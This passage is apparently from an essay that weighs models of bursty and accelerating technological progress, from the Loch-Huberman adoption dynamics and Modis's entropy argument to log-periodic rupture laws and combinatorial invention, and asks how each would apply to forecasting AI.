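Technology may still advance in bursts, whatever the cause. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026) looked for such bursts in 1.74 million catalogue records of electronic components. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level reached by the top 1 percent of each year's products. They recorded an advance whenever the best level so far rose by more than about 26 percent.

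Of the 63 bursts they found, 49 lasted only one year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79 percent of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. Some of the stasis comes from the method, because a record of the best level so far stays flat until a later year beats it. Even so, the results fit a study of 14 technologies by Sood and Tellis, which M'Hamdi and Jeong cite. Sood and Tellis found a series of steps more often than a single S-curve.

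M'Hamdi and Jeong also tried to forecast the bursts, using a larger set of 204 capabilities. One group of forecasts used four facts about each capability's own history, including the time since its last advance. The other used those four plus twenty facts about competing manufacturers and the range of products on sale. The extra information made the forecasts worse in 15 of the 19 test years.

The gaps between advances in electronic components were irregular, with a standard deviation that averaged about 79 percent of the mean gap. Once M'Hamdi and Jeong allowed for slow changes in the overall rate, they found no firm evidence of a pattern in the timing. Electronic components aren't AI systems, but these data are far richer than any list of AI eras and still don't show a regular schedule of advances.

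Forecasters could also count attempts instead of years. M'Hamdi and Jeong describe work by Yin and Wang, who found regularities in the number of attempts between one record and the next across various scientific and technical tasks. Using this for AI would require forecasting how many serious attempts researchers will make each year, which depends on money and interest as well as technology.

### Loch and Huberman's model

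The best case for applying punctuated equilibrium to technology is a model of users, rather than species, that Christoph Loch and Bernardo Huberman published in 1999. In the model, people choose between an old technology and a new one while both improve gradually. Each technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and people resist switching. As M'Hamdi and Jeong explain, these two effects can make usage change abruptly even though the technologies improve gradually.

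Suppose, as a simplified example, that an old technology has a quality of 10 and gains up to 4 points in proportion to the share of people who use it. Everyone uses it at first, so it is worth 14. A new technology starts with a quality of 5, improves by one point a year and can earn the same bonus, but nobody uses it yet. By year 5 its quality matches the old technology's, but people still gain nothing by switching because the old one has the bonus. After year 9 the new technology's quality exceeds 14 and the first users switch. Each switch makes the new technology more attractive and the old one less so, and the rest soon follow. Usage stays near zero for nine years and then rises quickly, although quality improves at a constant rate.

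AI has plausible counterparts for each part of this model. Programmers share tools built for transformers, chip designers optimize for them, and companies would have to rewrite software to replace them. A rival, such as the state-space model, might therefore need to be much better than transformers to come into wide use. Researchers could use the model to predict when that would happen, but only if they measured these advantages. In the example, raising the bonus for widespread use from 4 points to 8 delays the change from year 9 to year 13. Baciak and Cellucci mention Loch and Huberman's work but don't estimate any of these quantities for AI.

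The model describes when people adopt a technology, but most milestone lists date inventions or first releases. The model might help explain why people took up chatbots so suddenly, but it wouldn't explain why the transformer appeared in 2017. Modis's 2025 list comes closer to what the model describes, since he dates each milestone by when society began to feel its impact.

Other models also produce stasis and bursts, so even a clear pattern of them in AI use wouldn't prove that Loch and Huberman had found the cause. *Modelling diffusion of innovations in a social network*, by Guardiola and Díaz-Guilera, produces similar bursts with a different rule. Each person in the model sees what neighbours have gained from a new technology and upgrades if the gain is worth the cost. A logistic equation with a delayed ceiling also produces bursts. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need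 data on why people switched as well as when.

### Coffee, cream and complexity

Modis also uses thermodynamics to support his claim that complexity will soon fall. Entropy is, roughly, the amount of information needed to describe every detail of a system, including the random ones. In a closed system, which exchanges nothing with its surroundings, entropy tends to rise until it reaches a maximum. Complexity in the everyday sense can rise and then fall. A layer of cream on top of coffee is easy to describe, and so is the uniform mixture, but the swirls halfway through mixing take much longer to describe.

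Aaronson, Carroll and Ouellette (2014), in *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems*, simulated this on a square grid that started with cream in the top half and coffee in the bottom half. In one version, the particles interacted, with one neighbouring pair of cream and coffee particles swapping places at each step. In the other, each cream particle moved randomly and independently, and any number could share a cell.

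To estimate entropy, they saved the grid as a file and measured its size after compression, since random detail is hard to compress. To estimate complexity, they first blurred the grid by replacing each cell with the average of the cells around it and sorting the averages into mostly coffee, mixed or mostly cream. Then they compressed the blurred version. Blurring removes most of the random detail and leaves the larger shapes that a person would notice.

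In both versions entropy rose, while complexity first rose and then fell. But Aaronson and colleagues noticed that their method could create false complexity, because averages close to the border between two categories could be put in either one by chance. They proved that complexity never becomes large when the particles are independent. When the particles interact, the evidence for a real rise and fall is only numerical, and they left a proof as an open problem.

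The result also depends on how one defines complexity. Aaronson and colleagues considered four definitions. One of these, sophistication, would almost certainly stay low throughout in any system with such simple rules. Another, which measures how much a region's past reveals about its future, can stay high in a slowly changing cup even after the liquids have mixed.

### From the coffee cup to human history

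Modis defines entropy as a system's information content and complexity as its capacity to incorporate information at a given time. From these definitions he derives

C = dS/dt

where C is complexity and S is entropy. If entropy follows an S-curve, complexity must follow a bell-shaped curve and peak when entropy is rising fastest. Modis acknowledges that the equation is a direct consequence of his definitions, but he thinks it could be valid more generally and cites the coffee simulation in support.

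The simulation is evidence against the equation. Independent particles mix just as thoroughly as interacting ones, so their entropy also rises from low to high, but their complexity never becomes large. Their entropy jumps at the first step, when all the particles can move at once. By Modis's equation, complexity should be high at that moment, before any swirls have formed.

The interacting version also fits poorly when the grid size changes. Aaronson and colleagues found that maximum entropy and the time to reach peak complexity both grew roughly in proportion to the number of cells. Entropy therefore rose at about the same average rate on large and small grids. If complexity were equal to that rate, its peak should have stayed about the same too, but it grew in proportion to the grid's side length.

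Human history also differs from a cup of coffee in that the Earth isn't a closed system. It receives energy from the Sun and radiates heat into space, and the heat carries away roughly twenty times as much entropy as the sunlight brings in. Living things and societies can therefore keep building ordered structures for as long as the energy lasts. Modis concedes that his milestones describe a "non-equilibrium open system". He cites work that gives the rate of change of entropy a major role in such systems, but that role doesn't imply that the rate must peak and then fall.

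If the Earth loses entropy about as fast as it produces and receives it, its total entropy hardly changes, so dS/dt is close to zero. Modis's equation would then make its complexity close to zero too, however many cities and computers it had. He could avoid this odd result by counting only the entropy that human activity produces, but he would then need a reason why that production must peak. The coffee cup analogy doesn't provide one, because mixing in the cup slows down only as it approaches equilibrium.

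Modis restores the closed system by including the whole universe, whose history he compares to the coffee cup. But Aaronson and colleagues put the universe's final equilibrium about 10¹⁰⁰ years in the future, and the universe is about 14 billion years old. Those figures don't place the peak of complexity within a few decades of the present. Modis quotes Carroll's book as saying that "complexity is about to begin declining", but on that timescale the decline need not begin this century.

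The equation also conflicts with how Modis uses his milestones. He calculates how much complexity each milestone adds, so the sum of these amounts should be total complexity, but his equation requires that sum to be entropy. Measurements might show which interpretation is better, but he considers it "hopelessly unrealistic" to quantify human complexity in absolute terms.

### Critical points in materials and markets

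The log-periodic power law, which matched Jin and colleagues' data almost as well as their own three waves, has a firmer physical basis because it describes how some materials break. A uniform material may fail without warning, but a varied one, such as a fibre composite, first develops many small cracks, which grow and join until the whole structure gives way. *Functional Renormalization Prediction of Rupture* cites Mogi's experiments, in which more varied materials gave stronger warning signs. The cracks emit sound, and the rate at which they release energy rises ever faster towards the moment of failure, called the critical point.

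The oscillations come from competition between cracks. When several cracks grow side by side, one that gets slightly ahead relieves the strain on its neighbours, and they stop growing. The remaining cracks are further apart and compete in the same way on a larger scale. According to *Icequakes as precursors of ice avalanches* (2009), a cascade of such instabilities produces the log-periodic pattern in models of crack growth. Each round of the pattern begins when the time left before failure has shrunk by a constant factor:

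λ = exp(2π/ω)

Here ω is the constant inside the cosine in the log-periodic formula. If ω is about 9.1, λ is 2, and bursts of cracking might come 40, 20, 10 and 5 hours before failure. Schmidhuber's intervals also halve, but his account has no equivalent of the competing cracks.

Researchers have tested the formula on real objects. *Predictability of catastrophic events* reports that a research team noticed the oscillations in sound recordings from pressure tanks for the European Ariane rocket. *Generalized q-Analysis of Log-Periodicity* cites strong evidence of them in recordings from seven tanks that ruptured under pressure. Sound recorded about 20 percent below the breaking stress typically predicts that stress to within a few percent, according to *Functional Renormalization Prediction of Rupture*. On a glacier, the rate of icequakes and the movement of the surface followed the formula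 before the ice collapsed.

This evidence has weaknesses too. Most of it comes from fitting the log-periodic formula itself, as *Generalized q-Analysis of Log-Periodicity* acknowledges. In *Critical Ruptures*, the fits for two series leave out the data from before the sound begins to accelerate. According to *Self-Consistent Theory of Rupture by Progressive Diffuse Damage*, nobody fully understands how materials break.

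The formula spread to other fields because researchers looked for the same curve there. After the work on rocket tanks, *Predictability of catastrophic events* extended the search to other events, including earthquakes, financial crashes and human birth. In a market, traders who copy one another might correspond to interacting cracks.

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette then applied the formula to history in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, which reports that world population and several economic indices share a critical date of 2052, give or take ten years. They expect a transition to a new kind of behaviour, which may already have begun, rather than an infinite population. They also propose that population, capital and technology each make the others grow faster. This could explain the acceleration, but the oscillations would need another cause, such as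 stages of growth that repeat at a fixed ratio.

Researchers can't rerun human history to check the formula's predictions, as engineers can by breaking another tank. To find the same mechanism in AI, they would first have to identify the competing parts, perhaps companies or research programmes, and then show that the success of one holds back its neighbours until competition resumes on a larger scale. Independent records, such as investment and test scores, should then oscillate with the same ratio λ and give the same critical date. A forecast made several years earlier should also have given roughly that date. Jin and colleagues' close fit to a single running total can't show any of this.

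### Inventions as combinations

Combinatorial invention is the most plausible of these mechanisms for technology, because engineers really do build new things from old ones. A larger stock of inventions allows many more combinations, so growth can be faster than exponential. As Solé and colleagues showed, it leads to a singularity only if each new invention draws on enough earlier ones, and they calculated how many are enough. Suppose that inventions lose their usefulness slowly, at a speed measured by γ, and that each new one draws on k earlier ones. If γ is 0.5, for example, an invention four times as old is half as likely to be used, where age means the number of inventions made since. The number of inventions N then grows as

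dN/dt ∝ N^(k(1−γ))

Growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if the exponent is greater than 1, which means that

k > 1/(1 − γ)

| Speed of ageing, γ | Earlier inventions needed for a singularity, k |
|---|---|
| 0 | more than 1 |
| 0.5 | more than 2 |
| 0.75 | more than 4 |
| 0.9 | more than 10 |

Whether a convergence date exists therefore depends on two numbers that researchers might estimate from patent citations. Solé and colleagues were more interested in the conditions for a singularity than in fitting data, and they don't estimate either number.

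Patents provide evidence against the simplest version of the theory, in which every invention becomes an ingredient for later ones. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) studied American patents from 1790 to 2010, using the patent office's technology codes to distinguish new ingredients from new combinations of existing ones. Throughout the period, inventors refined old combinations and developed new ones at a constant rate, but the appearance of new ingredients slowed significantly.

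This slowdown matters because growth depends on whether inventions feed back into the stock of ingredients. Let C be the number of ingredients. In the model that Bellina and colleagues fit to patents, the number of patents P grows exponentially with C:

P ∝ exp(β·C)

If every patent added an ingredient, increases in C and P would reinforce each other, and the formula would reach infinity at a finite date. If new ingredients instead arrive at a constant rate g, C grows by g·t over t years and P grows exponentially, in proportion to exp(β·g·t). If their arrival slows, patents grow more slowly than an exponential. New codes appeared at a roughly constant rate until 1980, so this model does not reach infinity at a finite date.

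Bellina and colleagues also warn against treating similar curves as evidence of one process. They criticize earlier authors for assuming that population and milestones accelerated for the same reason, since people reproduce in pairs but ingredients can combine in groups of any size.

Patent codes are only a rough measure of ingredients, because the patent office decides when an invention needs a new code. They probably also miss much of AI, since many AI researchers publish their methods in papers or as free software without patenting them. A similar test for AI would trace which components each new system reuses and count how often a new component appears. A list of milestones isn't enough for this test, because it records when each system appeared but not what its designers built it from.
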